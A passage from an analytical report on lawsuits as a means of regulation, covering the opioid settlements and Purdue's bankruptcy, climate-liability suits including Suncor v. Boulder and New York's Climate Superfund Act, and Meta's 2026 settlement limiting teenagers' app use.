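| Walmart | $3.1 billion | mostly in the first year |
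| Purdue and the Sackler family | about $7.4 billion | 15 years |

These settlements come to about $54 billion, and smaller ones make up most of the rest of the $60 billion total. That total is small compared with the harm. Engstrom and Rabin cite a 2017 White House estimate that the opioid crisis costs the country more than $500 billion a year, most of it the value of lives lost. At that rate, the settlements would cover about six weeks of that cost.

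### Purdue and the Sacklers

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, but the Sackler family, which owned it, did not. According to the Supreme Court, the family had withdrawn about $11 billion from the company, roughly three quarters of its assets, in the decade or so after the 2007 plea. This is a version of the judgment-proof problem, since the company that owed the damages no longer had most of the money.

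In 2021, the bankruptcy court approved a plan under which the Sacklers would pay $4.325 billion (Purdue Pharma, 2021). They later raised the amount to as much as $6 billion. In return, the court would stop anyone from suing them over opioids, including people who had never agreed to give up their claims.

In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that bankruptcy law does not let a court shield the Sacklers from claims by people who have not agreed to release them. A bankrupt company can escape its debts because it gives up nearly everything it has to its creditors. The Sacklers wanted similar protection, even from claims of fraud, without giving up their whole fortune. Congress had specifically allowed courts to protect outside parties in asbestos bankruptcies, and the majority took this as a sign that courts had no general power to do so. Claimants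 could still release the Sacklers voluntarily. The dissenting justices feared that the family would now have no reason to pay, and that victims would lose a settlement that nearly all of them supported.

The Sacklers agreed to pay more under the replacement plan, between $6.5 billion and $7 billion, and each claimant decides whether to release them from liability in exchange for a larger payment. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that more than 99 per cent of the creditors who voted were in favour. The court approved the plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. Anyone who did not release the Sacklers can now sue them, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026).

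The improvement over the earlier offer is smaller than it looks. The Sacklers were to pay $1.5 billion at once, $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in 2029, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. Assuming they pay the rest of the $6.5 billion in equal instalments over the following 12 years, and using a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, the whole sum was worth about $4.7 billion in May 2026. The claimants also waited almost two years after the Supreme Court's decision for the new plan to take effect.

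Individual victims will receive up to $865 million, about 12 per cent of the plan's $7.4 billion, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, a statement by Davis Polk, the law firm that represented the company. That share is small, but Purdue Pharma (2025) is right to contrast its plan with the opioid settlements outside bankruptcy, which send almost all their money to governments.

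Purdue no longer exists. Its business belongs to Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by a non-profit foundation. Knoa must supply addiction treatments and overdose-reversal drugs at no profit. Any surplus goes to state and local governments and the foundation, to be spent on reducing the harm from opioids, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). Governments therefore have a small financial interest in Knoa's opioid sales, much as they do in cigarette sales, although Knoa may not promote opioids.

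The Purdue case was not quite over in late 2026. Richard Sackler, who once ran the company, tried to keep his Connecticut mansion, whose sale is meant to help fund the settlement. Colliander (2026) reports in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* that the bankruptcy judge refused his request to stop the sale in late October and did not rule out evicting him. Some claimants had also appealed against the plan, arguing that its voluntary releases still did not satisfy the Supreme Court's ruling. Those appeals were pending in spring 2026, according to ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma*, an AI-assisted summary of the case.

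### What the companies must do differently

Some of the conduct terms forbid things the companies had already stopped doing. Johnson & Johnson agreed not to sell opioids for ten years, but it had stopped selling them in the United States before the agreement took effect. HMP Global Learning Network's *Purdue Pharma Bankruptcy Plan Approved* reports that Purdue's plan bars it from marketing opioids, lobbying or basing bonuses on opioid sales, and that a monitor checks its compliance. Purdue had already stopped promoting opioids to doctors in 2018. Terms like these mainly prevent a company from returning to its old methods.

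The distributors still supply opioids, and their settlement requires them for ten years to limit how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy can order, block and report suspicious orders, and cut off pharmacies that show clear signs of illegal resale. Sales staff may not influence these decisions. Federal rules already required distributors to detect and report suspicious orders, and McKesson had paid the government $13 million in 2008 and $150 million in 2017 over failures to report them. Much of the settlement therefore enforces an existing duty and specifies in more detail how to carry it out.

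The settlement requires the three distributors to pay for a new, independent clearinghouse that combines their data, so each can see a pharmacy's total orders from all three. Without it, a small-town pharmacy could order 40,000 oxycodone pills a month from each distributor, and if each investigated only orders above 50,000, none would notice that the pharmacy was receiving 120,000. The federal government already collected these figures but for years shared little of them with distributors.

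The limits can also keep medicine from patients who need it. Since the settlement took effect, pharmacists have complained that distributors delay or refuse legitimate orders and do not tell them their limits. The limits can affect buprenorphine, one of the main treatments for opioid addiction, because it is an opioid. A distributor risks a penalty if it ships too much but usually faces none if a patient goes without. A regulator writing a general rule would at least have had to hear from pharmacists and patients first.

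The settlements have also made company records public. Purdue's plan requires it to release more than 30 million documents, whereas its 2015 settlement with Kentucky let it keep records secret.

### Where the money goes

The lawyers and officials who wrote the opioid settlements knew that states had spent little of their tobacco settlement money on tobacco control. The distributors' agreement therefore requires governments to use at least 85 per cent of the money on opioid remediation, such as treatment, prevention and overdose-reversal drugs. Judge Polster also capped private lawyers' fees at 15 per cent of what local governments receive, less than half the rate that Harris County, Texas, had agreed to pay.

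The 85 per cent rule is weaker than it sounds because the agreement gives a long list of acceptable uses and allows others. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) describes the guidance as loose suggestions rather than strict requirements. Enforcement is also weak. New York's lead agency can withhold money from local governments that break certain rules, but it has never done so, according to KFF Health News' *Payback*.

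State and local governments reported spending or committing about $3.7 billion of opioid settlement money in 2025. The figure comes from KFF Health News, the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and Shatterproof, a non-profit group that works on addiction, which together catalogued about 17,500 uses of the money. *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026) reports that large amounts went to treatment, recovery housing and other services that researchers generally support.

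*Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026) found that housing projects received more than $340 million, about 9 per cent of the year's spending. Connecticut, for example, put $58.6 million into rental vouchers and case managers for people with addictions. One participant, Jason Fazekas, had spent decades addicted to heroin and often slept in stairwells. He moved into his own apartment in September 2026 and had been in recovery for nine months by October.

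Other purchases had little to do with addiction. Camden, New Jersey, spent $150,000 on street lighting, Carmel, Indiana, spent $130,000 on surveillance cameras, and Gilmer County, West Virginia, spent $36,200 on a pickleball court. Mullens, West Virginia, used at least $84,000 for insurance, utilities, vehicle repairs and other ordinary costs. These four examples total about $400,000, or roughly one dollar in every 9,000 spent that year, which is too small a share to show much about how well governments use the money overall.

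Louisiana's choice involves much more money. The state gives 20 per cent of its settlement funds to sheriffs, who have spent millions on police equipment and technology, according to *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026). Across the country, local officials control nearly half of the opioid settlement money. Supporters of local control say these officials know their communities best, but many of the officials have no background in addiction policy.

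Settlement money can also replace existing funding, which is harder to detect. Suppose a county spends $1 million of tax revenue a year on addiction treatment, then receives $1 million from the settlements. If it pays for treatment with the settlement money and moves the tax revenue to roads, its accounts will show that every settlement dollar went to treatment, but the county will provide no more treatment than before. The national settlements do not generally forbid this, although some states do. New Brunswick, New Jersey, reported spending $520,000 on homeless services as "budgetary offsets and allocations". *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a public dispute over the same practice in Washington, D.C.'s 2027 budget.

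A government short of money may reasonably keep an existing clinic open rather than start a new programme. If the clinic would otherwise have closed, the settlement money is paying for treatment, but spending reports alone cannot show whether it would have closed.

Much of the early money went unspent or left no public record. According to Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash is Being Used*, governments received more than $6 billion in 2022 and 2023, spent or committed about a third of it, and set aside another third. Researchers could not trace the rest. Saving some of the money is sensible because addiction will probably outlast the payments.

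### Did the lawsuits reduce the harm?

CDC figures show how prescribing and deaths changed as the litigation progressed. Some deaths appear in both death columns because many people die with more than one drug in their bodies.

| Year | Opioid prescriptions per 100 people | Deaths involving heroin | Deaths involving fentanyl and similar drugs | Litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 76 | 2,400 | 2,200 | Purdue's first guilty plea |
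| 2012 | 81 | 5,900 | 2,600 | Most patients' suits have failed |
| 2017 | 59 | 15,500 | 28,500 | Federal suits go to Judge Polster |
| 2020 | 43 | 13,200 | 56,500 | Purdue's second guilty plea |
| 2023 | 38 | 4,000 | 72,800 | National settlements are paying out |

Prescribing started to fall before the second wave of suits. About half of the decline between 2012 and 2023 had happened by 2017, and nearly nine tenths by 2020. None of the national settlements had taken effect by then, so their conduct terms cannot explain most of the decline. The threat of liability may have helped, but states were also closing clinics that sold prescriptions for cash and tracking prescriptions electronically, and in 2016 the CDC advised doctors to prescribe fewer opioids.

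Deaths did not fall when prescriptions did, because people who were already addicted could turn to illegal drugs. Engstrom and Rabin see this as an important difference from tobacco, since smokers who stop buying cigarettes have no deadlier black-market product to switch to. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a harder-to-crush version. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, concluded that users switched to heroin and each death the new pill prevented was offset by a heroin death. Restricting supply could still save lives in the long run by keeping new patients from becoming addicted.

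Earlier restrictions might have done much more good. When OxyContin was launched, a few states required doctors to use special triplicate forms for such drugs, and Purdue seems to have marketed less there. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) found that these states received less than half as much OxyContin in the following years, and that their overdose deaths grew much more slowly, even two decades later. This suggests that a successful suit in 2001 could have saved many lives if it had stopped Purdue's marketing, far more than the same terms could save 20 years later.

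It is too early to tell what the settlement money has achieved. Opioid deaths in the United States fell by about a third in 2024, from 79,000 to roughly 54,000, soon after governments began spending the money. But deaths also fell by about 17 per cent in Canada, where governments had recovered far less from opioid companies. Possible causes of the decline include a weaker supply of illegal fentanyl and wider use of overdose-reversal drugs, some of which the settlements paid for.

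No study appears to have isolated the effect on deaths of either the lawsuits or the settlement spending. Researchers could compare similar counties that received different amounts or spent the money at different times, but they would need to know what each county bought and what it would have bought without the settlement money.

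## Can courts make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage?

No American court has yet ordered a fossil fuel company to pay for damage from climate change. States and cities have tried since 2004, first by suing over emissions and later, as in the tobacco and opioid cases, by accusing companies of hiding what they knew. By autumn 2026 none of the current suits had reached trial, and the US Supreme Court was considering whether federal law rules out most of them.

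### Why climate change is the hardest case

Nearly everyone emits greenhouse gases, including the governments that sue and the taxpayers they represent. Gases from every source mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a flood in Colorado to one company's oil. Fuel companies also sold a lawful product that customers burned as intended. The same is true of cigarettes, but smoking mainly harms the smoker, while burning petrol harms people around the world, many of whom have never owned a car. Fuel has been far more useful than cigarettes, and for most of the last century it had no good substitute.

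Suppose one company's products account for 3 per cent of the emissions that have warmed the planet, and a flood would not have happened without that warming. The company falls far short of the 50 per cent threshold that courts normally apply, and so does each of its competitors. Scientists can now estimate how much warming raised the chance of a particular heatwave or flood, but a court still has to decide who is responsible for the emissions. It could make each company pay for its share or treat them all as contributors to a single harm. Either way, it would need a reason to hold the company that sold the fuel liable, rather than the airline, power station or driver that burned it.

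### From emissions to deception

The first large suit was against companies that burned the fuel. In 2004 a group of states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that together produced about 2.5 per cent of the world's emissions from human activity. They asked the court to cap the companies' emissions and lower the cap every year. They relied on federal common law, the judge-made law that federal courts apply to some disputes over pollution that crosses state lines. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act had displaced that law because Congress had given the EPA the power to regulate these emissions. Judges could not set their own limits even if the agency did nothing.

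In 2008 Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people, sued about two dozen oil, coal and power companies for money instead. The sea ice that once protected it from winter storms had retreated, so the village faced a move that could cost up to $400 million. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2012 because the Clean Air Act displaced federal common law claims for damages too.

In July 2017 two California counties and a small coastal city sued 37 fossil fuel companies under state law, and dozens of governments have since filed similar suits. The governments allege that the companies knew for decades that their products would warm the planet and misled the public about it. Basing the claims on state law avoided the *American Electric Power* ruling, which had expressly left open whether state claims could go ahead. The accusation of deception gave courts a reason to single out the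 producers, since drivers and airlines had not hidden anything. It could also appeal to jurors, as the tobacco companies' internal records had.

The drawback is that deception caused climate damage only to the extent that it increased emissions. Suppose the company with 3 per cent of emissions would have sold 10 per cent less fuel if it had been honest. Its deception would account for 0.3 per cent of the warming. A county with $1 billion in climate costs could then attribute $3 million to the deception, compared with $30 million to the company's products as a whole. The figure would be lower still if some customers would have bought from a competitor instead. The suits also accuse the companies of obstructing efforts to curb emissions (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). If the industry's campaign delayed climate laws, it could have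 raised everyone's emissions, but a plaintiff would have to show which laws would otherwise have passed.

### Eight years without a trial

Boulder County and the city of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor in April 2018 over the cost of heatwaves, wildfires, droughts and floods. The two sides spent the next five years arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court, according to Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies’ Appeal* (2026). Other defendants also tried to move their cases to federal court. In April 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals, and the suits stayed in state courts.

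Counts of the suits vary with what they include. Columbia Law School counted more than 30 pending in early 2026. The companies' lawyers say that 60 state and local governments have sued since 2017, a figure repeated by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that opposes the suits. New York's attorney general took ExxonMobil to trial in 2019 and lost, but that case was about whether the company had misled investors, not about climate damage.

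State courts have disagreed about whether the suits can proceed. The highest courts of Hawaii and Colorado allowed them, while trial courts in Maryland dismissed claims by Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County. A federal court dismissed a suit by Puerto Rican municipalities, partly because they had filed too late.

Filing deadlines are a particular problem for claims about old advertising. In 2024 the Colorado trial court dismissed Boulder's consumer protection claim, partly because the statements it cited were more than four years old when Boulder sued. The court allowed Boulder to rewrite that claim. It let the nuisance and trespass claims continue because the alleged wrong was still going on, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*.

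Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, has brought one of the largest claims, suing oil companies and trade associations over the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest and other harms. It wants about $51.5 billion, including $50 billion for an abatement fund to prepare for future heat and only $50 million for damage already done. Megaw (2026) reports in *Oil Giants Lose Bid to Kill Multnomah County’s $51 Billion Climate Lawsuit* that Judge Adele Ridenour denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss in November 2026. The companies had argued that the Clean Air Act covers the claims because emissions cross borders. The judge answered that emitting gases is different from failing to disclose their risks. The Supreme Court is now considering much the same distinction, so its decision could undo her ruling.

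### The arguments in Suncor v. Boulder County

The Supreme Court heard Boulder's case on 5 October 2026. The main question is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. ExxonMobil and Suncor, supported by the Trump administration, argue that federal law blocks any state-law claim for climate harm caused by interstate and international emissions.

Their broadest argument is that the structure of the Constitution bars each state from governing conduct in the others, so only federal law can deal with pollution that crosses state borders. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted a version of this in *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021). It held that federal common law applied because global warming was too national and international a problem for state law. But it also held that the Clean Air Act had displaced that federal common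 law, so the city had no claim.

The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in May 2025 by five votes to two. It held that once Congress had displaced federal common law, none of it remained to override state law. The court called the Second Circuit's approach "backwards reasoning", a phrase it took from Hawaii's highest court, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Colorado Supreme Court Blesses Climate Case* explains. The companies' position is more coherent than that phrase suggests, because if states never had the power to deal with interstate pollution, they did not gain it when Congress replaced judge-made law with a statute.

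The companies' second argument is that the Clean Air Act preempts the claims, because damages large enough to make companies sell less fuel would regulate emissions. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, replies on the environmental law blog Legal Planet that nearly all damages deter to some extent. If deterrence were enough for preemption, no state claim could exist alongside a federal safety programme. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld state punitive damages against a nuclear company even though nuclear safety was a federal matter. The Clean Air Act also preserves some state powers and legal claims.

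Each side can draw support from an earlier water pollution case, *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987). Landowners in Vermont complained about a paper mill across the lake in New York, and the Supreme Court ruled that they could sue under New York law but not Vermont law. Camacho stresses that the Court left the victims a remedy, while the companies stress that it stopped Vermont from applying its own law to a polluter in another state. Climate change has no single source state, so applying the rule strictly would require Boulder to sue under the laws of every place where someone burned the companies' fuel.

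Boulder avoids this difficulty if its case is about what the companies told the public. Its lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case was about deception, not emissions. Camacho argues that the Clean Air Act does not address marketing and that no federal statute has ever preempted a state claim of deception. The second claim goes too far, since federal law preempts some deception claims against airlines. But Congress wrote a broad preemption clause for airlines, and the Clean Air Act has no equivalent for the sale of fuel. The weakness in Boulder's argument is that all its losses came through emissions, whatever the companies said.

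*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that some justices seemed sceptical of the broad constitutional theory. Elena Kagan asked where the Constitution's text supported it. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people can often sue at home over harmful conduct in another state. But Brett Kavanaugh referred to a "wall of precedents" limiting states' role in interstate pollution, and even Kagan suggested that Boulder's theory of injury depended on excessive emissions.

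The preemption question became more complicated in February 2026, when the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. Boulder had argued that this could weaken the companies' case. The EPA says the Clean Air Act still blocks state claims over out-of-state emissions. If both the withdrawal and that reading of the Act stand, the federal government will not regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, and states will not be able to charge anyone for the harm those gases cause.

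### Can the Court decide yet?

The Supreme Court may not rule on any of these arguments. Federal law normally lets it review a state court's decision only after a final judgment, and Boulder's case has not even reached discovery. Boulder's brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*, points out that the Colorado Supreme Court has not decided whether Boulder has a valid claim under state law. The companies reply that the Court has made exceptions when a state court has conclusively settled a federal question, and that dozens of suits seeking billions of dollars make an answer urgent.

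The Constitution also requires that someone in the case have a concrete injury. At the hearing, ExxonMobil's lawyer acknowledged that the companies' only harm so far was the cost of defending themselves. Boulder's losses could meet this requirement if Boulder would have been entitled to bring the case in federal court, but that requires tracing those losses to the companies. The Court split four to four on a similar question in *American Electric Power*.

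Another tie is possible because Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in the oil company ConocoPhillips, withdrew a week before the hearing. The Court had not announced a decision by late autumn 2026. It normally decides each term's cases by early July.

| Possible result | Boulder's suit | Other climate suits |
|---|---|---|
| The Court has no jurisdiction yet | Continues in Colorado | Continue, with preemption still open |
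| Four-four tie on preemption | Continues, because the Colorado ruling stands | Continue, with no national precedent |
| Federal law bars claims over interstate and global emissions | Probably ends | Most probably end |
| Colorado cannot apply its law to emitters in other states | Deception claims may survive | Plaintiffs refocus on marketing |
| Federal law does not bar the claims | Moves on to discovery | Continue with a stronger legal basis |

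The Court could also settle the Clean Air Act question and leave open whether the claims interfere with foreign policy, an issue the companies argued only briefly. Even if Boulder wins completely, it would still have to prove its case to a Colorado jury. A loss may be more final. Republicans in Congress have also introduced bills that would protect fuel companies whatever the Court decides.

### New York replaces the trial with a formula

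New York tried to avoid most of the problems of proof by passing the Climate Change Superfund Act, signed in December 2024. The act would collect $75 billion over 25 years from large fossil fuel producers and spend it on projects such as flood defences and better drains. It is named after the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste sites even if they were not negligent.

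The Act applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2024, counting fuel they extracted or refined anywhere in the world. The state does not have to prove deception, negligence or a link between a company and a particular flood. The formula, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 76-0103*, can be written as

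payment = $75 billion × (E − 1) / S

where E is the company's emissions in billions of tonnes and S is the sum of E − 1 over all the companies that have to pay.

Suppose three companies are responsible for 9, 5 and 4 billion tonnes. Their emissions above the threshold are 8, 4 and 3 billion tonnes, or 15 billion in total, so they owe $40 billion, $20 billion and $15 billion. Each may spread up to 92 per cent of its bill over the next 24 years.

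This is similar to the market-share liability that courts applied to the makers of DES, except that each DES maker paid only for its own share of the harm. New York's total is fixed, so if one company avoids paying, the others owe more. If the largest of the three had too little connection with New York for the state to charge it, the other two would owe about $43 billion and $32 billion for the same emissions as before.

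The Act would also do little to reduce emissions. A company cannot lower its bill by producing less fuel now, because the bill depends on what it produced before 2025. The tobacco settlement charged companies for each new pack they sold, which raised prices and discouraged smoking. But this weakness helps New York in court. The state says it is raising money to deal with harm inside New York, not regulating pollution around the world, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026). That defence would be harder to make if the state had charged companies for future sales.

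Two federal judges have rejected the defence anyway. On 31 August 2026 Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for 22 states, led by West Virginia, and several business groups. She found "very little daylight" between New York's Act and the claims that the Second Circuit had rejected in *City of New York*, and held that the Clean Air Act precludes both. Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*, add that the EPA's withdrawal of its 2009 finding made no difference to her, because her reasoning depended on Congress having given the agency authority over emissions, not on how the agency used it. She also held that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs.

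The second ruling came on 23 September, in a suit by the federal government. Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again* reports that the judge agreed New York had overstepped its authority. New York has appealed both decisions to the Second Circuit, whose own 2021 ruling is the main obstacle, so the state's best hope may be that the Supreme Court rejects that ruling's reasoning in Boulder's case. Vermont has a similar law, also being challenged in court, and about ten other states have considered one.

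The rulings limit what a state legislature can gain by replacing a lawsuit with a statutory formula. A statute can remove the need to prove causation, and because elected representatives have debated it, it also answers one of the main complaints about regulation by litigation. But a state statute is as vulnerable to federal preemption as a state lawsuit.

### A farmer in Peru and an order against Shell

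Courts outside the United States have said more about whether a company can be liable for climate change at all, because they do not have to decide how American states and Congress divide power. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German power company RWE in Germany. A glacial lake above the city had grown as the ice melted, and he feared it would flood his house. His lawyers attributed 0.47 per cent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE, so he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting the city, or about €17,000.

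The appeal court in Hamm rejected his claim in May 2025 after almost ten years of litigation, including a visit by the judges to Peru. But the court accepted that German property law could make a large emitter pay for preventing harm in another country, in proportion to its share of emissions. Neither the distance nor the number of other emitters was a complete defence. He lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 per cent, and any water that reached it would probably do little damage.

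The court accepted a form of proportional liability, which avoids the 50 per cent threshold. Its decision does not bind courts in other countries, or even all German courts. The case also shows that individuals are poorly placed to bring such claims. Years of expert evidence and a trip to the Andes cost far more than the €17,000 at stake, and Lliuya could continue only because environmental groups supported him.

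In the Netherlands, the environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell for a change in conduct instead of money. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. This included emissions from the fuel its customers burned, although for those Shell only had to make a serious effort. The order was much closer to regulation than anything the American plaintiffs have obtained.

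An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on what percentage a particular company had to cut. It also doubted that making Shell sell less fuel would help, because other companies could supply the same customers. The case then went to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The appeal court's point about other suppliers applies to any order against a single seller. A tax or limit on the whole market would avoid this problem. Damages could avoid it only if most producers had to pay them, and many of the largest producers are state-owned companies that foreign courts can rarely reach.

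### What investors expect

Share prices give a rough idea of how seriously investors take these suits. An event study compares a company's share price around the date of some news with the price expected from the movement of the rest of the market. If a share normally moves in line with the market but falls by 0.4 per cent on a day when the market rises by 0.2 per cent, the unexplained change is −0.6 per cent.

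*Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 108 climate suits between 2005 and 2021 against 98 companies listed in the United States and Europe. A new suit or an unfavourable ruling lowered a company's value by 0.41 per cent on average. The biggest fossil fuel and cement producers lost more, 0.57 per cent after a filing and 1.5 per cent after an unfavourable ruling.

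For an oil company worth $400 billion, those falls would equal about $2.3 billion and $6 billion. Both amounts are much more than the legal fees for one case, so investors seem to think the suits could matter. But these amounts are also far less than the sums plaintiffs demand, which suggests investors expected most claims to fail or settle cheaply.

These estimates could be too low if investors expected a suit and had already sold their shares. They could also overstate the effect of a single suit, since investors may take it as a sign that others will follow. Courts had issued few rulings against large producers by 2021, so the 1.5 per cent figure is less certain than the average for all suits. Oil companies' shares often move by more than 1 per cent in a day when the price of oil changes, so their executives could easily overlook a fall of 0.57 per cent.

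## What does Meta's 2026 settlement show about regulating software through lawsuits?

In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to limit how long teenagers can use its apps and to pay most US states at least $12 billion over ten years. The settlement came less than three years after the states filed their main suit in October 2023, while the climate suits filed in 2017 have yet to reach trial. Meta can also apply the remedy quickly because it can change an app for every teenager at once, whereas asbestos stays in buildings for decades.

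### Suing over the design instead of the posts

A teenager who blames social media for her depression has the usual difficulty proving the cause, because school, family or illness could also explain her depression. She also faces Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally stops courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. If thousands of posts about dieting led her to stop eating, she usually cannot sue Instagram for showing them to her.

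Plaintiffs' lawyers avoided this by suing over the companies' own features, such as notifications, like counts, face-altering filters and endless feeds. A notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child regardless of what the post says. An important precedent was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents' claim that Snap had designed a dangerous product did not depend on anything a user had posted. Plaintiffs have since brought similar claims against the makers of AI chatbots.

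Critics think the distinction is artificial. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that plaintiffs have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, which would leave little of Section 230. The objection has some force, since people keep scrolling through an endless feed only if it has posts they want to see. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal multidistrict litigation over social media in Oakland, California, ruled on the features one by one in November 2023. She allowed product claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and appearance filters, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms, and the lack of default time limits or night-time blocks. The next year she set similar limits on the states' claims of unfair design, but let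 their deception claims go ahead.

Section 230 does not protect a company's own statements, so it does not block claims that a company deceived the public. The states alleged that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws by misleading the public about the risks to young people. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, obtained through discovery. As in the tobacco and opioid suits, the states did not have to prove what had made any one person ill. They also alleged that Meta had broken federal privacy law by collecting data from children under 13, a claim that requires no proof of psychological harm.

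### The trials of 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The next day, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million. In June the trial judge refused to overturn that verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July. In August New Mexico won a judgment of nearly $1 billion in a related case.

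Meta takes in $6 million about every 15 minutes, so the Los Angeles verdict mattered mainly for what it implied about the cases still pending. A Kentucky school district's suit was due in June to be the first of more than 1,200 similar school district suits to go to trial. The companies settled it in May for about $27 million, of which Meta paid $9 million, TikTok and Snap $8 million each, and YouTube $2 million, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Meta, TikTok and Other Social Media Giants Agree to $27 Million Settlement*. The same amount for 1,200 districts would total about $32 billion, though districts vary greatly in size and the companies had reason to pay extra to avoid a first verdict in the school district cases. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, points out that the defendants had chosen this case to go first.

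The trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland on 18 August. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, put the possible damages at up to $1 trillion. Penalties can reach such totals because consumer protection laws set them per violation. California allows up to $2,500, so a court could impose up to $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of two million teenagers, and far more if it counted several for each. A judgment anywhere near $1 trillion was very unlikely, but Meta could not reliably predict the sum. It settled in the second week of the trial, after more than two years of negotiations.

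### What Meta agreed to

The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, a total of 51 attorneys general, although Meta's announcement also gives the number as 52. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and that Florida's attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts".

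Under the agreement, teenagers by default get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and the apps lock from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen the daily limit. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours, so a teenager who has used up the allowance on short clips can still watch a long programme.

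Meta must also mute most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must interrupt teenagers with a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use and with longer pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of total use in a day. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order.

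These terms work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must apply an age check to every user in the participating states. If Meta buys a commercial system, it may mistake no more than 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3 per cent of those aged 13 to 15. Teenagers mistaken for adults could escape the limits. The targets for systems that Meta builds itself are looser at first. Meta must treat a new user as a teenager if it has not assessed their age within 14 days.

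An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to fix it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute points out in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the states also have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never see whether the limits reduced use. By contrast, the Minnesota tobacco settlement and the Purdue plan both made company records public.

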